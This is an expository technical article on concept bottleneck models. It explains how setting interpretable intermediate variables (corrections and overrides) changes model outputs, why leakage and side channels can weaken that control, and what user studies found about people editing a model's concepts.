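# Controlling AI behaviour by setting interpretable intermediate variables to target values

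## What it means to set an intermediate variable

Machine-learning systems turn an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a disease grade, through a long series of calculations. In most systems, the intermediate results have no names and mean nothing to a reader, but some systems compute a few that do have a clear meaning. For example, a system that grades knee X-rays may first compute how far the space between the bones has narrowed, then use that number to arrive at the grade. A *concept* is a quantity inside a model that has a human-readable name and should track what the name describes. Where the output depends on a concept, a person can change the output by overwriting the concept's value, without retraining the model or changing the input.

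*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea the form that most later work builds on. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the input and then computes its output from those concepts. Systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way as early as 2009, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues trained modern networks to work in these two steps on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and studied what happens when a person edits the predicted concept values.

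### Notation and a worked example

A neural network is a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are the *activations*, and each position in a list is a *neuron*. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is accurate, but it does nothing to give an intermediate activation a meaning.

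In a concept bottleneck model, one layer represents named quantities, called concepts. The *concept encoder* g maps the input x to a list of concept values, g(x), and the *predictor* f maps that list to the output, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In the knee model, x is a 512 by 512 pixel X-ray and g(x) has ten entries, including joint space narrowing and bone spurs at several places in the joint. The predictor receives only these ten numbers, not the X-ray itself.

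An *intervention* replaces an entry of g(x) with a chosen value, leaves the other entries alone and computes f again. The encoder does not run a second time. Take a made-up model with two concepts, c1 for joint space narrowing and c2 for bone spurs, and let the predictor be a weighted sum:

grade = 0.2 + 1.0·c1 + 0.8·c2

For some X-ray, the encoder returns c1 = 0.5 and c2 = 0.5, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1. If a person sets c1 to 2, the grade becomes 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.6. The rise of 1.5 is the change in c1 times its weight. Because f is a weighted sum here, anyone who knows the weights can calculate the effect beforehand. The knee model of Koh and colleagues instead uses a small three-layer network as its f, so the effect of more narrowing can depend on how many bone spurs the model has found.

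Setting a yes-or-no concept to true or false also requires choosing a number, because f often receives an unbounded score rather than a probability. A squashing function converts the score into a probability, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, which can't be entered. Koh and colleagues instead use the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

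The edit changes what the model computes with, but not the X-ray, the knee or the patient. It also differs from altering the input. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, distinguishes the two. In a model that examines skin, a user can overwrite the value of "dots" or digitally enhance the dots in the photograph until the detector picks them up. The encoder then runs again on the altered photograph, which may also change the values of other concepts.

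A concept also does not have to cause the label. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling is correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. A model can still predict arthritis from swelling, and correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve the prediction. But the change from 1.1 to 2.6 in the example describes how the output of f changes, not what would happen to a patient whose joint space narrowed.

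### Variables built in and variables found afterwards

Developers can build the variables into a network. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, then penalise the network during training whenever a neuron departs from the value a human annotator gave. The drawback is that every training image needs a label for every concept.

A recent variant does not need a special layer. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes systems that take a text or data record and a set of questions, each with a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option rather than free text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a commercial example. A developer then writes a rule that turns the answers into an action. Skirzyński and colleagues count such a system as a concept bottleneck model, with the answers as its concepts and the rule as its f. Overwriting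 an answer and reapplying the rule is an intervention in the sense above.

Researchers can also take a network trained without concepts and look for them afterwards. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) belongs to a line of work that converts a layer of a trained network into a concept layer. In large language models, researchers more often look for a *linear direction*. The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear direction is an arrow in that space, represented by a fixed list of numbers. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the arrow and adding up the results gives how far the point lies along the arrow.

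With two activations (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the direction stands for politeness, a higher reading should mean a politer reply. Adding a positive multiple of the direction to the activations raises the reading. For example, adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a reading of 5. This is the usual form of *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs to change its output. *Clamping* holds the reading at a fixed number whatever the input.

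It is easier to find a direction in a model's activations than to know what it represents. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a weighted combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for applying the standards of causal inference to such claims, add that a concept may occupy several dimensions. Two teams with different data can then find different directions that each capture only part of the same concept.

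### Corrections and overrides

A person can set a concept either to its true value for the given input, which is a *correction*, or to a value they want, whether or not it is true, which is an *override*. Suppose someone changes c1 from 0.5 to 2 in the X-ray example. This is a correction if the X-ray shows marked narrowing that the encoder underrated. It is an override if the joint is nearly normal and the person wants to see how the model would grade a bad one. The result is 2.6 either way, because f receives only the number and cannot compare it with the image.

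Corrections and overrides need different tests. One can score a correction by checking whether the new output is closer to the right answer. An override may have no right answer, so the test is whether the output changed as intended and whether anything else changed with it. Most of the evidence on classifiers concerns corrections. *V-CEM* (2025) notes that researchers normally replace predicted concepts with the true labels, on inputs that resemble the training data. Good results from such corrections carry over only partly to overrides, mainly because concepts tend to occur together.

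Concepts tend to occur in certain combinations. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the example of birds, where a black crown usually comes with a black throat. A standard intervention changes only the entry the user sets. If the user sets "black crown" to true for a pale bird, f receives a black crown with a pale throat, a combination that may never have occurred in its training. Corrections carry this risk less often because the true values describe an actual bird, but correcting one entry while others stay wrong can also produce an unusual combination.

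Park proposes updating the other concepts when a user sets one. The model assumes a number of hidden types, each with its own typical concept values. When a user sets a concept, the model multiplies each type's weight by the probability that type gives the chosen value, rescales the weights to sum to one, and uses them to predict the remaining concepts. Suppose portraits fall into two equally likely types, "dressed up" and "plain", and that earrings and a necklace each appear with probability 0.75 in the dressed-up type and 0.25 in the plain one. Setting "earrings" to true raises the weight of "dressed up" from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of a necklace from 0.5 to 0.625. On four image and synthetic datasets, Park found that these interventions improved predictions more than interventions on the rival models did.

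Those were corrections, however, and the logic suits corrections best because a true value is evidence about the rest of the picture. When a user overrides a value, the new value is evidence only of what the user wants. A user who asked for earrings and got a higher chance of a necklace may reasonably regard the necklace as an *off-target effect*, an unintended change.

### Three conditions for control

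Setting a variable gives control over a model's behaviour if the variable represents what its name describes, if the output depends on that variable and not on some other path from the input, and if f behaves sensibly at the target value. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Setting a variable also overwrites any information it carries beyond the concept it is named for. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that the usual training rewards a neuron for predicting its concept but does nothing to keep out other information, known as *leakage*. In the worst case, the neuron could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. If the narrowing value in the knee model also carried traces of the patient's age, setting it to 2 would change both without the user knowing. Typed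 decision models have a similar problem because each option has a short label and a written definition, which can disagree. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) separates the two experimentally and finds that the label overrides the definition. A developer who rewrites the definition but keeps the old label may therefore have less control than the interface suggests.

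Dependence matters because a value that f ignores is a dial with no wire behind it. The clearest case is a network that predicts concepts and label side by side from the same image: editing the concepts there does nothing to the label at all. The common case is partial. Many designs add a *side channel*, a path by which input information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts, because a set of concepts rarely holds everything the task needs. Change the example to

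grade = 0.2 + 0.1·c1 + 0.8·c2 + 0.9·s

where s is an unnamed neuron that also happens to pick up narrowing from the image, and equals 0.5 here. The grade is 1.1, as before. Set c1 to 2 and it rises to 1.25 where it used to rise to 2.6. The side channel goes on supplying the old reading, because an intervention leaves it alone, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) specifies for its own design.

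Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much models rely on such a side channel by counting how often their answers matched those they gave once the channel no longer carried information about the input. Models trained only for accuracy relied on it heavily, even in a task of adding two handwritten digits where the concepts contained all the information required. When training penalised disagreement between the two sets of answers, the models responded more strongly to corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests checking from the outside whether a model bypasses its concepts, since such a model should react weakly to both right and wrong values.

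The behaviour of f matters because training shapes f only around the values it receives during training. In the example, setting c1 to 3 makes f output 3.6, although the knee grades used by Koh and colleagues stop at 3. A subtler mismatch can arise even when a radiologist corrects a variable to its true value. If developers train f on the encoder's predictions, which tend to be uncertain values like 0.5, the definite values that the radiologist enters differ somewhat from those f was trained on.

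Values that are each ordinary can also cause trouble when combined. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose every pair of values that a network naturally produces for two activations lies within a distance r of some centre. One input lands on the right-hand edge of the circle and another on the top edge. Combining the horizontal value of the first with the vertical value of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than any natural point can be. The same can happen with a region of nearly any shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each activation does not depend on the others.

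Leaving the natural region can be harmless. Grant and colleagues show that later layers may cancel the displacement, so that it has no effect. The displacement may instead activate a pathway that normal inputs leave dormant, and the output can then look right in the test but go wrong elsewhere. In image generators, the effects of unusual values can be visible. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that pushing a concept past its target value sometimes also changed hair colour or skin colour.

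All three conditions may hold only for the kinds of input on which they were checked. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on, can break any of them. An encoder may have learned to recognise narrowing from a quirk of one hospital's scanner. A side channel that was harmless on clean images may pass on meaningless information from noisy ones, a problem *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) examines. And f may receive combinations of concept values that were impossible before. Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately created this last problem with pictures of fictional robots. Their training set covered six of ten foot shapes and had a concept for each, so a robot with one of the other four shapes has "false" for every foot concept. These values are correct, but f never received that combination in training. With all concepts corrected,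 the standard concept bottleneck model correctly classified 92 per cent of the robots with familiar feet and 77 per cent of those with unfamiliar ones.

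## Knee X-rays and bird photographs: correcting a classifier's concepts

Koh and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether correcting a model's concepts improves its answers. They chose grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying bird species, two tasks in which people already reason with named features. Most later work on corrections reuses their bird data, so how they prepared it affects how widely the results apply.

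### The two datasets

The knee images come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The 36,369 data points, each covering one knee at one visit, come from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded the severity of disease in each knee and scored 18 individual signs of it. Koh and colleagues kept ten of these signs as concepts. They dropped the other eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays, which left the encoder too few examples to learn from.

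The radiologists had scored most of the signs only in patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for everyone else, so some of the "true" concept values in these experiments are assumptions rather than radiologists' scores. The zeros also made the two lowest severity grades almost impossible to distinguish using the concepts, so the researchers merged those grades and used a scale from 0 to 3.

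The bird data consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Online workers with no expertise in birds labelled the photographs and disagreed over, for example, whether a reddish-brown belly counts as red. Koh and colleagues settled this by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. This removes noise, but it also makes the attributes describe the species instead of the individual bird, so someone who supplies many true attributes comes close to naming the species.

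### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder g and the predictor f. The true concept values are c, and the true output is y. L_C is the total penalty for wrong concept values across all concepts, and L_Y is the penalty for a wrong output. Each sum runs over the training examples.

- *Independent*: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
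- *Sequential*: g minimises the same sum as before, and then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- *Joint*: f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)].

In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and receives predictions from the encoder g only when the model is used. In sequential training, f learns from those predictions and can adapt to their errors. Joint training also adjusts g's concept predictions to suit f, and the number λ sets how heavily training penalises concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose training doesn't tie its intermediate values to the named concepts.

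The table gives the errors before anyone corrects a concept. The knee column shows the root-mean-square error on the 0 to 3 scale, and the bird columns show the share of photographs that the model misclassified. The last column is for a test with changed backgrounds, described below.

| Training | Knee error | Bird error | Bird error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |
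| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |

Predicting only from ten concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. On the bird photographs, predicting only from concepts lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points, but joint training recovered most of that loss.

### What the corrections did

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. For the knees, they used separate data to find which concepts improved the grade prediction most when corrected, then corrected them in that order on every X-ray. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

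A single radiologist provided most of the concept values, while at least two read each X-ray to grade severity. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require careful studies with people.

The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but the best of them once all ten concepts were correct. The difference comes from the inputs used to train f. As an exaggerated example, suppose there is one concept, the right grade equals the true narrowing, and the encoder always reports half of it. A sequentially trained f learns to double its input. If the true narrowing is 2, the encoder reports 1 and f returns the right grade, but if a radiologist corrects the 1 to 2, f returns 4. An independently trained f learns to return its input unchanged, so it gives 1 without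 the correction and 2 with it.

A joint model's concept values can also stop representing what their names suggest. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee task, the values in the concept layer matched the true concepts less closely, and entering the true values slightly increased the error. Training had rewarded the encoder for producing whatever values helped f predict the grade. A correction therefore replaced a number that f could use with one that represented something else in f's learned mapping.

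For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections helped less when the researchers replaced the small network they used for f with a single weighted sum, although accuracy before the corrections was about the same. Task and concept accuracy are therefore not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

Correcting the bird models took more steps. For the sequential and joint models, Koh and colleagues set a concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. They corrected related attributes together because they assumed that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour instead of answering yes or no for each one. They supplied a value only if the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird. Because they picked the groups at random, many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question, and it took several to produce a large gain.

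Corrections again helped the independent model most, but they did not improve the joint model. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was because the percentiles are an arbitrary choice of number. They retrained the joint model so that f received probabilities between 0 and 1, which allowed true values to be entered directly. Corrections then worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

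### Changing the backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading cues. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one kind of background for each species. In training, for example, all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they reshuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

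The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while the concept models misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent. A network that goes straight from image to species can learn to use the background as a shortcut. An attribute such as black wings belongs to many species and so appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. This protected the concept models only partly, as their share of wrong attributes rose from about 3 per cent on the ordinary photographs to about 7 per cent.

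The researchers warn that the advantage depends on the concepts and the kind of change, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The setup favoured concepts because the backgrounds were more closely correlated with the species than with any attribute. The test also measured only uncorrected predictions, so it does not show whether corrections still work on unfamiliar images. Later studies examined that question.

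### Updating the other concepts

Correcting one concept also provides evidence about the others, so Park's model updates them too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) had already done this using correlations between the concept scores.

Their encoder predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept scores. For each image it returns an average score for every concept and a table of covariances, which record how strongly each pair of scores varies together. When a user sets the score of concept A, the model updates the average of concept B by the standard rule for normal distributions:

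new average of B = old average of B + (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × (new A − old average of A)

Suppose the scores are standardised to a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Raising A by 2 then raises the expected value of B by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If B's expected value was −1, it rises to 0.6, and the probability at that value rises from about 0.27 to about 0.65. The variance of B falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. When a user sets several concepts, the full formula adjusts for the overlap between them, so that information shared by two corrections is not counted twice.

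The rule needs a number for A, but the user has only said "present". Choosing that number with the percentiles of Koh and colleagues can move A's score in the wrong direction. If the encoder already gives A a score of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, confirming that A is present lowers its score by 1, which lowers B's by 0.8.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues replace the percentiles with a *confidence region*, a range of scores that are plausible under the predicted distribution. Their method moves the score only in the direction the user indicated, and picks the score within that range that makes the user's answer most probable. It uses this score only to update the other concepts, because f receives the corrected concept as a yes or no.

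However, the method still treats "A is present" as if it meant "A has this particular score". A higher score always makes "present" more probable, so the method sets A to the highest score in the range. For a single standardised concept and a 99 per cent region, that is about 2.6 above the predicted score, and B moves by about 2.1. Exact conditioning would instead use every score that A might have and weight each by how probable it makes "present". If A starts at an average of 0, this raises its expected score by only about 0.4 and B's by about 0.3, so the method moves B roughly six times as far as the user's answer justifies.

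The exact calculation has no closed formula when the scores follow a normal distribution. Park avoids this problem by using the hidden types described earlier. With them, the exact update is simple arithmetic and doesn't require searching for a suitable score.

In Park's tests, a simulated user always corrected the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. After five corrections on the bird data, the latent class model identified 96.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 87.5 per cent for the stochastic model and 76.8 per cent for a standard one. All three had started between 67 and 73 per cent. On two collections of small everyday photographs, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, which Park attributes to overly large adjustments to the concepts with the least certain predictions.

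The bird result probably overstates how well methods of this kind work. Every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a model that learns typical combinations of labels can largely learn the species. The gain was smaller on the everyday photographs, where an automatic system had labelled each image. On the ten-class collection, accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of corrections was 84.5 per cent for the latent class model, 83.0 per cent for the better of two stochastic versions and 81.9 per cent for the standard model.

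More accurate concept values also do not guarantee more accurate final predictions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several ways of choosing the number to enter when correcting a concept. The confidence region method often gave the most accurate concepts, but a method labelled "hard" typically gave the best or nearly the best final predictions.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) extend the same calculation to a side channel by putting unnamed variables into the joint distribution alongside the concepts. Correcting the concept "joint space narrowing" would then also shift an unnamed neuron that had picked up narrowing from the image and would otherwise keep its old value. During training, they also penalise the model for answers that are still wrong after every concept is set to its true value. They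 report that their model predicts better than competing models when the named concepts are incomplete, and that corrections still work. However, they kept the percentile rule, which presumably still pushes in the wrong direction occasionally.

### When people make the corrections

All these experiments take the true values from the dataset, so they assume an expert who never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their bird results optimistic. Studies with real users have found smaller gains, and sometimes none.

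In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose skin conditions in ten images. Participants could move a slider for each of the model's concepts and see whether the model's answer changed. Seven of them made 93 edits, of which 14 changed the answer. Those who made edits got 78.6 per cent of the diagnoses right and those who did not got 78.0 per cent, but the difference means little with so few people.

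In a second study, 104 people without special expertise played Blackjack with advice from a model. Players agreed with the model more often in games where they had edited its concepts (86.7 against 77.1 per cent), but the researchers found no significant improvement in their moves. The researchers concluded that being able to edit the concepts sometimes led people to trust the model too much. The edits often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's final answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model weighed the concepts differently from its users.

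Many of these edits may not have been corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 edits by the dermatology group and 160 of the 243 in Blackjack as "feature adjustments", in which someone chose an in-between value or changed the same concept repeatedly. Some of these people were unsure of the right value, and others were testing how the model reacted to values they wanted. This can help a person understand a model, but we shouldn't expect it to raise accuracy as a correction does.

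Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger studies with 705 people in total. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each model had six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items each participant saw. The researchers randomly gave people no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could edit.

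| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 per cent, significantly higher than in the group that saw only the model's answer. The researchers note that the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email study. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as a striped chest, while the email concepts included matters of judgement such as "operational tone".

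The participants also missed most of the model's mistakes. In the sparrow study they edited 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the right ones; in the email study the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Even people who edit wrong values far more often than right ones can make an accurate model's concept values less accurate overall. If a model got 90 of 100 values right and every edit were left in place, people editing at the sparrow rates would fix about three wrong values and spoil four or five right ones. At the email rates they would fix about two and spoil about eight.

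### Imperfect experts and limited budgets

Skirzyński and colleagues used their pictures of fictional robots to measure how mistaken corrections affect accuracy. They compared perfect corrections with corrections from a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80 per cent of the time, and from a language model that looks at the picture. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model that had all the relevant concepts. Without corrections, the model classified 84.5 per cent of the robots correctly.

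| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Correcting one concept worked nearly as well as correcting all of them when the corrections were perfect, and better than correcting many when they came from the simulated expert, which was right 80 per cent of the time. The encoder could do no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, so the expert improved on it for that concept. For concepts that the encoder usually got right, the expert probably introduced more errors than it removed.

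The language model was also right about 80 per cent of the time overall, but it recovered only 11 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42 per cent for the simulated expert. These figures cover both the full set of relevant concepts and a set that annotators might have drawn up from a sample. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers for that one concept, the gains swapped too. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a corrector will be, unless the corrector is accurate on the concepts the encoder tends to get wrong.

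A developer's reasonable-looking choice can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The researchers imagined a developer who assumes that knees should never count against a particular type of robot and restricts the predictor accordingly, which set the weight on knees to zero. Without corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it no longer depended on the encoder's predictions about knees. But correcting every concept improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model.

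Even perfect corrections can lower a model's accuracy if the labels used in training were poor. When an automatic system had labelled the training concepts, setting every concept to its true value lowered the standard model's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage, because rounding the model's own concept predictions to yes or no caused a similar drop.

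Checking concepts also takes time. In a second benchmark from the same researchers, a model decides whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The model must be right on 99 per cent of the boards it decides, and it passes the other boards to a person, who can check some of the concepts. The researchers define the work saved as the share of boards that the model decides minus the average share of concepts that the person checks.

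On clearly legible boards, the standard model saved 79.8 per cent of the work with no checks and 81.9 per cent when a person checked up to three concepts on each undecided board. Checking every concept let the model decide more boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5 per cent. These averages varied widely between training runs, but the reason for the pattern is clearer. Many invalid boards break only a few rules, and the predictor often could not classify them confidently even when given the true value of every concept.

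Several methods are designed to make better use of a person's time. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* presents ways of choosing which concepts to correct when there isn't time to correct them all. It also raises problems with the reliability and fairness of corrections. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a system that stores past mistakes and people's corrections to them. The system compares each new input with the stored cases, and can then warn of a likely error or reapply an old correction. One good correction can therefore help with many inputs, but the system would presumably also repeat mistaken corrections.

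### Testing whether the names matter

A rise in accuracy after an edit does not prove that the concepts' names are accurate, because changing many numbers at once might help for some other reason. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* by applying the same kind of edit with the concepts shuffled.

Their model scores an image and a piece of text on the same list of concepts and picks the class whose text best matches the image. For each concept labelled as present in an image, they add half of the 90th percentile of the positive scores to its score, whereas most other studies replace the value. In the control, they add this amount to the wrong concepts while keeping the number of additions per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same.

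| Accuracy | No edit | Correct concepts | Shuffled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday photographs | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| Bird photographs | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The gain disappeared when the labels no longer matched the concepts, so it did not come simply from raising some of the scores. On the bird photographs, the correct edits fixed 60.67 per cent of the model's mistakes but also changed 9.92 per cent of its right answers. Stronger edits did considerably more harm.

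The shuffling control doesn't rule out the possibility that the concept labels gave away the answer. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images with an object detector that looked only for concepts associated with each image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the list of concepts to push would strongly hint at the class, and shuffling would destroy that hint along with the concepts' meaning. A stricter test would use labels from someone who had seen the image but did not know its class.

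## Noisy and unfamiliar images: when correct values do not rescue the answer

Koh and colleagues, and most researchers after them, corrected concepts on images much like those in the training data. But people have most reason to step in when an image is poor or unusual, because the encoder tends to get concepts wrong on such images. A radiologist may still see narrowing in a grainy X-ray when the model fails to detect it, and entering the true value should correct the grade. In some models the grade stays wrong even when every concept is right, because the predictor also receives information that the concepts' names do not cover.

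### Leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses *mutual information* to divide leakage into two kinds. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the value the model computes for it, and Y the output.

- *Task leakage*: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The model's narrowing value predicts the arthritis grade better than the true narrowing does.
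- *Interconcept leakage*: I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂). The model's narrowing value reveals more about bone spurs than the true narrowing does.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found task leakage in models of the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the predictor's errors in the grade were between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Estimates that represented only the concept could not have produced such low errors, so they must have carried other information about the grade. When the encoder learned the concept without regard to the grade, the errors were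 much closer to those from the true values.

Separate training does not remove all leakage, though. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave a model two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a set of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every digit, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers trained the encoder first, then trained a predictor on its two probabilities. The predictor correctly classified 69 per cent of the digits as odd or even, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

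The information came from small differences in the probabilities. A digit shaped a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher value for "is a 4" than a digit that looks nothing like one, so the value roughly indicates where the image lies among the others. In this collection, an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most was enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. The "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with that position.

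Now suppose someone corrects both concepts. The new values are all correct, but they are the same for every image, which erases the information the predictor was using. The predictor then returns the same answer for every image, and accuracy drops from 69 to 50 per cent.

One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the predictor receives it. This limits the information each concept can carry, but many rounded concepts together can still carry a good deal. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models that do this, with concepts trained separately from the task, as free of leakage by definition, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, drawn at random, captured more about the digits than one might expect.

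### Incomplete concepts and the case for leakage

Removing leakage can also make a model less accurate. A set of concepts is complete if the input provides almost no further information about the output once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Most sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts are true. A model given only two of the concepts can determine the label when they agree, but when they differ the label could be either. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. The best possible score from two concepts alone is 0.875, and an ordinary network given their true values scored exactly that.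 A jointly trained concept model with the same two concepts scored 0.999 because its two concept values also contained information about the missing concept.

The researchers then gave the model an extra, unnamed neuron, hoping it would represent the missing concept and stop the named ones from leaking. This did not work reliably. In some training runs the neuron held information about the named concepts instead, and the named concepts still leaked.

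The same pressure exists with real photographs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and four colleagues compared models on a set of bird images and on a set of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They also made an incomplete version of each set, keeping a random quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts. The table shows the share of clean images each model classified correctly without corrections.

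| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain concept bottleneck model | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

When most of the concepts were missing, the plain model lost 11 to 15 percentage points, while the *concept embedding model* lost at most about two. The latter represents each concept with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single number. For every image it computes two embeddings per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. Because the model computes both embeddings from the image, they can also carry other information that helps the predictor. They therefore act as a side channel, even though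 the model's diagram shows only concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should accept some leakage of this sort. Suppose a model has to recognise reptiles but nobody labelled "scales". If the model can use only the labelled concepts, it cannot do the task well. It can't fully explain its answers either, since those concepts do not determine them. The common objection that leakage makes a model uninterpretable is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of interpretability.

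The proposal is to allow *benign leakage*, Espinosa Zarlenga's term for letting the model use extra information as long as corrections still lead to good answers. To encourage good answers after correction, training penalises those that stay wrong after full correction, a penalty that Marcou and colleagues later adopted.

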